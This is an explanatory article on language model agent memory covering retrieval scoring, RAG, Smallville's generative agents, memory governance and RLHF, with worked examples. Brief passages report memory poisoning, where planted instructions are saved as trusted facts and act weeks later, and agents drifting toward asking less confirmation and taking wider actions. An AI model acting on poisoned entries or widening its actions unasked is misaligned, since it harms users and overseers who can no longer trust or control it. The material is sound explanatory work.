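# Memory, importance scoring and trust in language model agents

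## What an agent's memory consists of

A language model agent is a language model run in a loop: it reads a situation, chooses an action, receives the result and repeats. Companies use agents to maintain code, answer customers and manage calendars, work that spans days and many separate conversations. An agent's memory is the set of records that carry information from one step or conversation to a later one, together with the rules for writing, selecting and deleting them. Research on agent memory has grown quickly since 2023, and surveys published within a year of one another still use the same word for different things.

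### Why the model needs a store outside itself

A language model ordinarily keeps nothing from one call to the next. What it retained from training is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and is called parametric memory. Using the model doesn't change the weights. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning the developer's program resends the whole conversation with every new message. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request and disappears within an hour of its last use. The guide also notes that developers can write the model's earlier replies in the history themselves. Apart from its training, then, the model has no record of earlier events except the text it is given, and it has no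 independent way to check that text.

The context window is the limited amount of text a model can read in one call, including the reply it is composing. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a working memory. Developers measure its size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's announcement *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* gives those two models a window of one million tokens, enough for several long novels. However, Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect it calls context rot. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) adds that models recall material from the middle of a long input less reliably than material from either end, and that long inputs cost more to process.

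Du gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on one large codebase for a week. Without memory, it relearns the directory layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. The usual remedy is a memory store, a set of records kept outside the model and available to later calls. Du cites results from MemoryArena, a benchmark of connected tasks spread over several sessions, in which task completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when an agent that actively managed its memory was replaced with one that had only a long context. However, *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for memory shared by several people, found that putting the long history in the prompt often gave the best overall balance of usefulness and protection, though it used a lot of tokens. Whether a store works better than a long context depends on the task and the budget.

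With a store attached, the agent's loop has two parts, which Du writes as follows (lightly simplified):

*a*ₜ = π(*x*ₜ, R(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ), *g*ₜ)

*M*ₜ₊₁ = U(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

The first line gives the action *a* at step *t*, which the model π chooses from the current input *x*, the active goals *g*, and what the reading function R retrieves from the memory *M*. The second line gives the memory at the next step, which the function U produces from the old memory, the input, the action, the feedback *o* from the environment and any signal *r* of success or failure. In a well-designed system, U appends new entries and also summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes. The agent's actions affect what it writes to memory, and those entries affect its later actions, so one bad entry can harm many later steps.

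### How the agent finds a record again

A memory entry is one record in the store, with its text and its metadata: time, source and scores. A store soon holds far more entries than the window has room for, so each step needs a way to pick a few. The commonest method compares meanings by arithmetic. A neural network turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred or more) that represents the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Cosine similarity then measures how nearly two such lists point in the same direction:

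cos(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| |*m*|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions.

Suppose the debugging assistant has to answer "Why did the build fail?" and the question's embedding, simplified to three made-up numbers, is (1, 2, 2). Its length is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The embeddings of the three entries below also have length 3, so each entry's score is the dot product of its embedding with the question's, divided by 9.

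| Entry | Embedding | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The build crashed on Friday after the library upgrade | (2, 1, 2) | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 0.89 |
| The test suite takes nine minutes | (2, 2, −1) | 2 + 4 − 2 = 4 | 0.44 |
| Never write to the production database | (2, −2, 1) | 2 − 4 + 2 = 0 | 0.00 |

Doubling the first entry's numbers to (4, 2, 4) would leave its score at 0.89, since the longer length cancels out.

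Top-*k* retrieval returns the *k* entries with the highest scores. With *k* = 2, the model reads about the crash and the test suite, but not the rule about the production database. If repairing the build involves resetting a database, the agent needs that rule most. Du classes top-*k* among fixed rules that are predictable and easy to debug but ignore context, and argues that the hard problem in a large store is returning the most useful records rather than just the most similar. Top-*k* also returns *k* entries even when none is close to the query. Very large stores use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds most of the close entries without comparing the query with every entry.

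A user's question can be a poor search query. Someone who asks "Why did that crash?" wants the log from two sessions ago, which may share no words with the question, so some designers have the model rewrite the query first. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu et al., 2026) lists further controls that similarity search lacks, including time filters, contradiction checks, and the option of returning nothing when the stored evidence is weak or stale. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches passages from a collection and adds them to the model's input, uses the same search method, usually on documents that the model did not write.

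### Kinds of memory

Most classifications of agent memory borrow from psychology. The CoALA framework uses psychologists' terms to divide language agents' memory into working, episodic, semantic and procedural memory, and *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) calls this division the field's default reference. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead divides memory into working, factual and experiential memory, which only partly overlaps with CoALA's scheme.

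| Kind | What it holds | Example | Category in Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | The text now in the context window | The current request and the files open for it | Working |
| Episodic | Dated events | One character in a simulated town saw another painting in the park at 3 pm | Factual |
| Semantic | Facts detached from the occasion of learning them | The user writes dates as day, month, year | Factual |
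| Procedural | Skills and routines | A tested program for making an item in the game Minecraft | Experiential |

"Experiential" is the term most likely to mislead. Hu and colleagues use it for what an agent learns from attempting tasks, including general strategies, runnable skills, and near-verbatim records of past attempts, which another author might classify as episodic. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) uses it for whatever the system has inferred about how a user works, in contrast to facts read directly from chats and files. The two differ in reliability, since a fact read from a source holds until the source changes, while an inference needs confirmation through use. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, use "memory" itself for mechanisms inside the model and exclude agents' external stores.

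One piece of experience can pass through several kinds of memory. In Du's example, an agent handles returned goods, and each request is an episode. After hundreds of requests, the agent may infer a general rule that customers whose goods arrived damaged within seven days qualify for express replacement. This merging or summarising of entries into fewer, shorter ones is called consolidation. When a new request arrives, the agent loads the rule into working memory beside the details of the case, and a stored script (procedural memory) supplies the steps. Du says that most current systems implement only two of these layers well and use crude rules to move material between them.

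The psychological terms also suggest more structure than the software has. Han and colleagues caution that a retrieved episode is an engineered record and should not be assumed to be a recollection. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) compares language model agents with Soar, an older cognitive architecture that kept the types of memory separate. In a language model agent, skills, facts and events are often the same sort of text with different tags, and nothing in the software stops a lesson about procedure from overwriting a fact.

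### The life of an entry

When a user corrects the format of a date on 5 January, the agent writes an entry recording the correction. It writes similar entries on 12 January and 1 February, then merges the three into one statement of the user's preference, with an embedding so that later queries can find it. When the user asks for an invoice in March, the agent retrieves the statement and uses the preferred date format. In June the user moves to an office with a different convention, and the agent updates the entry by overwriting it or marking the old version as superseded. Finally, the agent forgets the entry because it has expired, the store is full or the user has asked for its deletion. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) divides the maintenance of entries into resolving conflicts between versions, evicting entries to limit growth, and merging redundant ones.

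Hu and colleagues instead divide the cycle into three operations, formation, evolution and retrieval. Ding and colleagues use ten. Their additions include validation, a check between writing an entry and letting the agent use it; audit, which reconstructs the entries behind a given action; and rollback, which reverses the decisions that a bad entry caused. They also coded 435 publications by the stages each one touches, and found that 269 deal with retrieval, 200 with writing, 128 with organising, 127 with updating, 66 with forgetting and 27 with rollback. One work can count under several stages, and the survey presents its corpus as a scoped map of the field, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, about four times as many works deal with retrieval as with forgetting, although deletion is hard to do properly because copies can survive in summaries and embeddings made from the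 original.

### What "importance" can mean

Many designs give each entry an importance score, a number for how much the entry matters regardless of the current query. Generative agents, which log their experience in plain language and draw conclusions from it, use such a score. In everyday use, "importance" is a looser term that can refer to whether an entry is worth storing, worth retrieving now, or worth keeping. Designers answer these questions at different times and from different evidence.

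When an agent writes a memory entry, it can observe the event but can only guess at later needs. Han and colleagues describe the trade-off: a system that writes eagerly recalls the most but accumulates noise and private data, while a selective one uses fewer resources and accumulates less of both but can miss a rare fact that matters later. At retrieval, the agent also has a query, and it selects entries mainly by relevance, which is how closely an entry matches the present situation. Many systems add recency, a score that falls with the time since an entry was written or last used. When the agent later decides whether to keep an entry, the store may also hold a record of how often the entry was retrieved and whether it helped.

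Whether to store, retrieve or discard a piece of information are separate decisions, and they often call for different judgments of its importance. A hotel room number is worth storing and retrieving often during a two-day stay, but is useless afterwards. A patient's allergy may go unretrieved for years, yet a medical agent that discarded it could endanger the patient's life. A payment card number would be relevant to every purchase, but a cautious designer would still keep it out of the agent's memory. A single score fixed at the time of writing cannot guide all of these decisions, because some of the evidence arrives only later.

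### What "trust" can mean

"Trust" likewise mixes whether the agent may rely on an entry with whether people may rely on the agent.

Similarity scores have no bearing on the first of these, since a false entry can match a query perfectly. Ding and colleagues distinguish a fact that the agent merely holds from one that it has licence to act on. They model each record as a list of eight fields:

*s* = ⟨*v*, *a*, *c*, *m*, *p*, *r*, *k*, τ⟩

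The value *v* is the record's content. The authority *a* is what permits the record to influence an action, and the scope *c* is the set of users, tools and times for which it may do so. The field *m* determines how the record may change. The provenance *p* is where the record came from and how it has been processed. A handle *r* links the record to the decisions it influenced, *k* marks it as evidence, preference, policy, skill or commitment, and τ is its time. According to the survey, most systems represent only the value explicitly. An agent in such a system may recall a stored credential correctly but use it after the user's permission has lapsed.

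The field *k* matters because the harm from a bad entry depends on what the entry can do. A mistaken note misleads the agent, whereas a tampered skill is executed. The harm can also be delayed. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that save planted instructions as trusted facts because entries aren't checked when they are written, and says the attack can come weeks or months after the poisoned entry.

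Whether people can rely on an agent depends on its conduct. Behavioural trust is trust measured by what one party risks on another, regardless of how much trust the first party says it has. Trustworthiness is how far a party's conduct justifies the trust placed in it. An agent with an accurate, well-sourced memory store can still ignore a rule it has just retrieved, and a careful agent can do damage by acting on a false entry that looked sound. Long use can also change an agent's conduct without putting any obvious falsehood in the store, and tests of recall do not detect that kind of change. Ding and colleagues cite work in which routine interactions gradually made an agent less likely to ask for confirmation and widened the range of actions it would take.

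### Governance

Governance, for an agent with memory, means rules on who may write, read, correct and delete memories, rules on what the agent may do, and checks that people and programs follow these rules. *AIM* (2026), a framework for memory in systems with several users and agents, gives examples. The system may update one of a user's memories only when that user supplies new information that contradicts or builds on it. A request to recall something must trigger a search, even if the search finds nothing. No user may delete another user's memories, and a request to delete a memory that does not exist changes nothing. Someone with access to the log of operations can check whether each rule was followed.

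Rules about memory can conflict in use. An agent can disclose a secret to the wrong person while answering correctly, or refuse a legitimate request because it guards secrets too tightly. *GateMem* therefore scores shared memory jointly on how useful it is to people entitled to an answer, how well it controls access, and whether deleted information stays unrecoverable.

Where a system stores experience limits the controls anyone can enforce on it. Han and colleagues ask how a system can prove what it remembered and remove it when necessary. They judge external stores the strongest on provenance, permissions and deletion, and memory inside the model the weakest. External stores make these controls possible, but someone still has to build them. Only 72 of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' corpus address who or what authorises an entry to influence an action.

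## Keeping experience as text: retrieval-augmented generation and generative agents

Much of today's practice of keeping memory as text outside the model comes from two designs. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), introduced in 2020, searches a collection of documents before the model answers. The generative agent, introduced in 2023, searches a log of its own experience and ranks the entries by age and importance as well as relevance.

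### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined two pre-trained neural networks, a retriever and a generator. The retriever finds passages that match a question, and the generator reads the question together with a passage and writes an answer. They call the generator's weights parametric memory and the searchable passages non-parametric memory. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages and computed an embedding for each in advance.

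The retriever gives each passage *z* a probability, given the question *x*:

*p*(*z*|*x*) ∝ exp(*d*(*z*) · *q*(*x*))

Here *d*(*z*) is the passage's embedding, *q*(*x*) is the question's, and the dot between them means the dot product. The exponential function turns any score into a positive number. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The retriever divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Unlike cosine similarity, the dot product also depends on the lengths of the embeddings.

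The system keeps only the few passages with the highest probabilities (five or ten during training). The generator reads each of them separately with the question, and its predictions for an answer *y* combine in a weighted sum over the retrieved passages:

*p*(*y*|*x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z*|*x*) *p*(*y*|*x*, *z*)

The first factor is the passage's weight. The second is the probability that the generator gives the answer after reading that passage.

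Suppose someone asks which currency Scotland uses, and the retriever returns three passages with invented dot products of 3, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 28.5, so the weights are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. If the generator gives "pound sterling" a probability of 0.8 with the first passage, 0.5 with the second and 0.1 with the third, the answer's overall probability is

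0.705 × 0.8 + 0.260 × 0.5 + 0.035 × 0.1 ≈ 0.70

The first passage supplies about four-fifths of that total. It would have the same weight if it matched the question equally well but named the wrong currency.

This version, RAG-Sequence, treats each passage in turn as the basis of the whole answer. Another version, RAG-Token, repeats the weighted sum for every token, so different passages can shape different parts of a sentence. Lewis and colleagues had RAG-Token write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway that named *The Sun Also Rises* and *A Farewell to Arms*. When the generator began each title, the passage on that book had the most influence. After the title's first token, the passages' influence evened out, apparently because the generator's weights already stored the titles from training and the passages were needed only to cue them.

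The training data had no labels showing which passages to retrieve. Training adjusted the question encoder and the generator to raise the probability of known correct answers, so a passage that made the correct answer more likely gained weight for similar questions. The passage encoder stayed fixed because changing it would have required recomputing the embeddings of the whole collection.

On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, RAG-Sequence gave exactly the expected answer 44.5% of the time with a generator of only 400 million parameters. T5, which had 11 billion parameters and answered from its weights alone, reached at most 36.6%. On the development questions, RAG-Sequence's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 41.2% when the researchers froze the retriever during training, and to 31.8% when they replaced it with BM25, which scores passages by the words they share with the question.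 On a fact-checking test, BM25 did slightly better than the trained retriever, perhaps because the claims centred on names.

The system also produced the expected answer in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained it. This improves accuracy but makes the passages weaker evidence, because an answer may not have come from the source shown beside it.

Brown, Roman and Devereux (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, still use the 2020 design as the baseline for describing 128 highly cited studies. Ordinary practice has become simpler, however. According to Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, the default is now to put all the retrieved passages in the prompt of an unmodified model. This approach uses no weighted sum. The retrieval scores determine which passages the model reads, but how much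 each passage affects the answer depends on the model's own processing.

### Documents and experience

A RAG collection normally holds text written by people other than the model's user, or at least written for another purpose. Tang and colleagues give the examples of a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news. Someone chooses these documents and prepares them for searching before the first question arrives. By contrast, *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the raw form of an agent's memory as a set of trajectories, which are chronological records of what the agent observed and did. The same search code works on both, but nobody has edited the agent's failed attempts and mistaken reasoning out of the trajectories.

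An advantage of both kinds of store is that changing the text changes what the system can report. Lewis and colleagues demonstrated this with 82 political offices whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the same RAG system who held each office, using a Wikipedia index from one date or the other.

| Index | Correct for the 2016 leaders | Correct for the 2018 leaders |
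|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The researchers had not retrained the model between the two rows. The result also depended on replacing the whole index at once. But an agent's log usually keeps the old statement and adds the new one, so a search can return either. The formula for *p*(*z*|*x*) has no term for a passage's age or source, or for the harm of missing it. Luo and colleagues point out that outdated knowledge can remain highly relevant in meaning and often fails without any visible sign. For example, after a user moves house, the old address still matches "Where should the parcel go?" about as well as the new one.

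### When the agent controls the search

The original RAG system searched once per question, so it could not recover from a bad first query. Later designers added loops that took the next query from the text generated so far. The biggest change since 2025 is in what controls the loop. Tang and colleagues call retrieval agentic only when the model itself chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop as it works, so a fixed program that always searches three times doesn't qualify. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between one-shot retrieval and an agent that can refine its queries during a task.

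Developers increasingly train this behaviour instead of describing it in a prompt. *Search-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to increase a reward, to teach models to issue searches while reasoning. Two models improved on RAG baselines by 41% and 20% on average, with the same retriever and training data. These gains are relative, so a 41% improvement would raise an accuracy of 30% to about 42%. *ReSearch* (2025) also trained models to search, without giving them worked examples of the reasoning steps.

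A reward for the final answer doesn't show which of several searches helped. Tang and colleagues describe newer methods that reward individual turns, for instance by how much information each added. *Agentic-R* (2026) applies a similar idea to the retriever, scoring a passage both by its relevance to the current search query and by its contribution to a correct final answer. This kind of training is harder to apply to personal memory, since few entries in a record of someone's working week come with a question and a known correct answer.

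Giving the model control over retrieval also means that an agent may skip a search it needs, because models judge the limits of their own knowledge poorly. Tang and colleagues observe that a mistaken decision about whether to retrieve shows up only as a weaker answer, with no trace of what went wrong. Extra searches also take time and money, and they note that a fixed workflow may be cheaper and more reliable for simple queries. For an agent's memory, missed searches are the more serious problem. An agent may have dietary restrictions stored but fail to look them up before booking a restaurant.

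### The memory stream and its three scores

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) applied retrieval to an agent's own history. They built Smallville, a simulated town of 25 characters whose behaviour came from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The researchers caution that words like "plan" and "remember" are figurative when applied to these characters. Each character began with a paragraph describing its occupation and relationships, which the program split into separate starting memories. From then on, everything the character perceived went into its memory stream, a list of entries in plain language. Each entry included the times it was created and last retrieved.

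The full list was too long for GPT-3.5's context window, and the researchers expected irrelevant entries to distract the model anyway. Summarising everything didn't work well either. The researchers asked Isabella, the agent who runs the café, what she was passionate about. When she worked from a summary of all her experiences, she talked about collaborating on events and keeping the café clean. With selected memories, she mentioned making people feel welcome and planning events such as a Valentine's Day party.

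To select memories, the program calculates three scores for each entry. The first is recency, which decays exponentially:

recency = 0.995^*h*

The exponent *h* is the number of game hours since the entry was last retrieved. The score halves about every 138 hours (ln 0.5 / ln 0.995), or a little under six days. Retrieving an entry resets *h* to zero, which makes the entry easier to retrieve again. If an entry is never retrieved, its score keeps falling.

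The second score is importance. The program has the language model rate each new entry's likely poignancy from 1 to 10. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a mundane event and a break-up as an example of an extremely poignant one. The model rated cleaning a room at 2 and asking a crush out on a date at 8. The rating does not change after that, although some later designs, including *MEMOIR* (2026), revise importance as the agent uses its memories.

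Poignancy is a better measure of importance for characters in a simulated town than for an office assistant, because a deadline or a password rule may matter a great deal without being poignant. Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, part of an open-source simulation library, adapts the design by having the model rate each event from 1 to 5 for its contribution to the task.

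The third score is relevance, the entry's cosine similarity to the query. The query describes the current situation, such as a conversation about what to study for a chemistry test.

These scores have different ranges, so the program rescales each of them with min-max scaling:

scaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The lowest and highest values are those found among the entries under comparison. The lowest becomes 0, the highest becomes 1 and the rest fall in between. If every entry has the same value, the formula divides by zero; Mesa-LLM's code then gives them all the midpoint. The final score is a weighted sum:

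score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The program puts as many of the highest-scoring entries into the prompt as the context window can hold.

### An example: planning dinner

Suppose a household assistant uses this formula and a user asks it to plan dinner. Its memory has three entries: the user's peanut allergy, last retrieved 200 hours ago; a pasta recipe, last retrieved 2 hours ago; and a note about tidying the calendar, last retrieved 10 hours ago. All figures in this example are invented. Each cell below gives a score before and after min-max scaling.

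| Entry | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user has a peanut allergy | 0.37 → 0.00 | 9 → 1.00 | 0.62 → 0.84 | 1.84 |
| The user liked a pasta recipe | 0.99 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 1.00 | 2.13 |
| The agent tidied the calendar | 0.95 → 0.94 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 0.94 |

The recipe outranks the allergy, even though the allergy's importance rating is more than four times as high. If the prompt has room for only one entry, the agent plans the meal without any information about the allergy. With room for two, the prompt includes both and their order matters little, but a real store might contain dozens of recent recipes, each of which could rank above the allergy.

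A designer could give importance more weight. With a weight of *w* on importance and 1 on the other scores, the allergy's total is 0.84 + *w* and the recipe's is 2 + 0.125*w*. The allergy comes first once *w* exceeds 1.16 / 0.875, or about 1.33. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a study of coding agents, used weights of 0.5 for recency, 2 for importance and 3 for relevance. Those weights would put the allergy ahead, 4.52 to 3.75. But a high weight on importance applies to every query, so the allergy would also tend to appear when the user wanted to book a meeting room.

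Min-max scaling makes the right weight hard to find because each score depends on the other entries in the comparison. Suppose the store also contains a note about repotting a plant, last retrieved 1,000 hours ago, with an importance of 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.20. The note is irrelevant to dinner and scores 0. But because it is now the least recently retrieved entry, the allergy's scaled recency rises from 0 to 0.37. This raises the allergy's total to 2.21 and moves it ahead of the recipe, which stays at 2.13.

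Scaling also magnifies small differences in age. Over Smallville's two days, the recency score of an entry that the agent never retrieved would have fallen only from 1 to about 0.79. After scaling, that entry can score 0 while a fresh one scores 1, which is as large as the gap in importance between the most trivial event and the most poignant.

### Reflection and planning

An agent with only a list of observations often can't answer a question that depends on a pattern among them. Park and colleagues asked Klaus, an agent playing a student in Smallville, which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with. Using observations alone, he chose Wolfgang, the dormitory neighbour he met most often but only in passing. The design includes reflection, in which the agent draws a conclusion from several entries and stores it as a new entry. With reflections, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest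 in research.

An agent reflects when the importance ratings of its recent events add up to more than 150, which takes 76 events rated 2 or 19 rated 8. In practice the agents reflected two or three times a day. The program gives the language model the 100 most recent entries and asks for the three most salient questions that those entries could answer. It then retrieves entries relevant to each question and has the model infer five insights, citing the entries that support them. One insight was that Klaus was dedicated to his research on gentrification.

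The program saves each insight in the memory stream with pointers to its evidence. Later reflections can build on it, which produces a tree with observations at the bottom and more abstract conclusions above them. The pointers are a simple form of provenance, since a developer who doubts a conclusion can follow them to the original events. A conclusion with pointers can still be wrong, though, and the retrieval formula doesn't favor observations over inferences.

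Agents also store their plans in the memory stream. When the researchers asked the model what Klaus should do at a given moment, without giving it a plan, he had lunch at 12 pm, again at 12:30 and again at 1, although each meal was plausible by itself. In the full design, the agent outlines the day in five to eight parts, then divides these into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. It can change the rest of the plan when it observes something that calls for a reaction.

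The importance rating thus helps to rank entries and determines how often the agent reflects. A model that gives every event a high rating will trigger reflection constantly. Its ratings will also do very little to help rank entries for retrieval, since only the differences between entries matter after min-max scaling.

### The Smallville evaluation

In 2023, Park and colleagues ran the simulation for two game days and then asked the agents 25 questions about their identity, memories, plans, reactions and reflections. Four versions of each agent answered, one with the full design and three with some or all of the memory removed. For each agent, a crowd worker who had watched a replay of the character's life also answered in the character's voice. Each of 100 raters ranked the five sets of answers for one agent by believability. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill,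 a system for rating players of online games, in which two equally rated competitors should each win about half the time.

| Source of the answers | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | 26.88 |
| Without reflection and planning | 25.64 |
| Crowd worker | 22.95 |
| Without any memory | 21.21 |

The differences were statistically significant except between the crowd worker and the version without any memory. The researchers used the crowd workers as a baseline for basic competence, not as the best that people could do. All four versions of an agent used memories from a simulation run with the full design, so the experiment measured the effect of withholding memories during the interview. An agent without reflection from the start would have lived through different events, and the researchers expect the differences would then have been larger.

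The study doesn't show that importance scoring helps. The researchers removed different kinds of memory, but they never removed the importance term from the retrieval formula or compared their equal weights with any others. They could have set the term's weight to 0 and repeated the interviews, though this would have tested only its effect on how entries are ranked. A full test of importance scoring would also need agents that reflect on a fixed schedule, because importance ratings trigger reflection in the original design.

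The simulation also tested whether information would spread. At the start, only Isabella's memory contained her plan for a Valentine's Day party. Two days later, 13 agents knew about it, and the researchers traced each claim to a conversation recorded in the agents' memory streams. News of another character's campaign for mayor spread from one agent to eight. The number of pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from about 50 to 222, out of a possible 300. Of the 12 agents who had heard about the party from others, five attended and three said they stayed away because of conflicting commitments. The other four expressed interest but had not planned to go.

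Retrieval was often incomplete. Rajiv, a painter, said he hadn't followed the election closely, although he had heard about the candidate. Another character, Tom, remembered that he was going to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but wasn't sure there was a party. The program had retrieved the entry about the discussion but not the one about the party. The formula scores each entry separately, so it doesn't ensure that linked entries are retrieved together.

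The agents seldom invented whole events, but they did add details. Isabella knew about the mayoral candidate and added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*, confusing him with the eighteenth-century economist from the model's training data. These mistakes mix stored experience with parametric memory, much as the RAG system did when it completed Hemingway's titles, although in that case the weights supplied correct information.

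The evaluation is now dated. It used only GPT-3.5, and models with much larger context windows could read far more of an agent's record at once. It covered two simulated days, yet it cost thousands of dollars and took several days to run. Raters judged whether answers were believable, which is a reasonable goal for game characters but too low a standard for an assistant handling someone's allergy.

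Most retrieval-based memories nevertheless still use the retrieval formula, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, presents it as the standard architecture. In one of the book's exercises, students add a fourth term for emotional tone that favours negative memories. There is still little evidence that the importance rating is worth the model calls it requires. When *Measure Before You Manage* adapted the formula to coding agents, the ratings took 285 extra calls over eight tasks. The agents repeated their tool calls about as often as they did under a rule that removed the oldest entries first, and the difference was not statistically significant. The study compared complete memory policies, so it can't isolate the effect of importance either.

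## Keeping experience in the model's weights: reinforcement-based alignment

Reinforcement-based alignment trains a model's weights with a reward that represents human or written preferences, whereas retrieval-augmented generation and generative agents change the text that the model reads. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which gained wide attention through the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

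### From comparisons to a reward

People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write a formula for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such judgements to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. A program fitted a reward function to their choices while the agent trained on the function's latest estimates. The contractors judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

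In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and called the result InstructGPT. They began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples. Contractors wrote many of the examples, which covered about 13,000 prompts. For each of another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so this collected many judgments with little work.

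The researchers then trained a second network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number *r*. For each comparison, training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(*r*_preferred − *r*_rejected)

The function σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*d*) turns the reward gap *d* into a predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer. A gap of 1 means odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' points predicts who will win.

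| Reward gap | Predicted preference | Loss | Strength of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The last column shows the steepness of the loss, which determines how much a comparison changes the reward model's weights. A comparison that the model gets wrong changes them far more than one it already predicts correctly and with confidence. The loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would make no difference, and a reward of 5 is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

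A comparison can also contradict the prediction because the contractor made a mistake. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. In Ouyang and colleagues' project, contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose judgments they had trained on, and 70% of those made by other contractors. The reward therefore reflects the preferences of a particular group, in this case about 40 people who followed OpenAI's instructions.

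### Training against the reward

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Leaving out an optional term discussed below, training maximises the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. The logarithm is positive for answers that training has made more likely. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from π₀, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is necessary because the reward model is an approximation. Without it, training tends to produce odd answers that score well but that people would dislike.

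For a single prompt, the best possible trade-off has a simple form:

π*(*y*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β)

Suppose an assistant that fills in web forms discloses the user's home address 60% of the time and asks for permission 40% of the time. In this invented example, the reward is 0 for disclosing and 1 for asking. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the probability of asking by e² ≈ 7.4 before rescaling, so disclosures fall to 17%. With β = 0.2, they fall to 1%. A smaller β makes the model follow the reward more closely, including any mistakes in it. Neither setting reduces disclosures to zero, because this kind of training can make an answer less likely without ruling it out. Real training only approximates the formula.

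RLHF improved the qualities that contractors were judging. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But RLHF also lowered scores on several standard tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by adding a term to the objective that rewards the model for predicting text from its original training. New training changes the same weights that store what the model learned earlier, so it can damage that earlier learning, whereas adding an entry to a text store leaves the other entries intact.

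### Current training methods

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised September 2026), Lambert distinguishes it from two other methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the format of questions and answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answer, for example by running tests on code or comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. Lambert describes preference training, such as RLHF, as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

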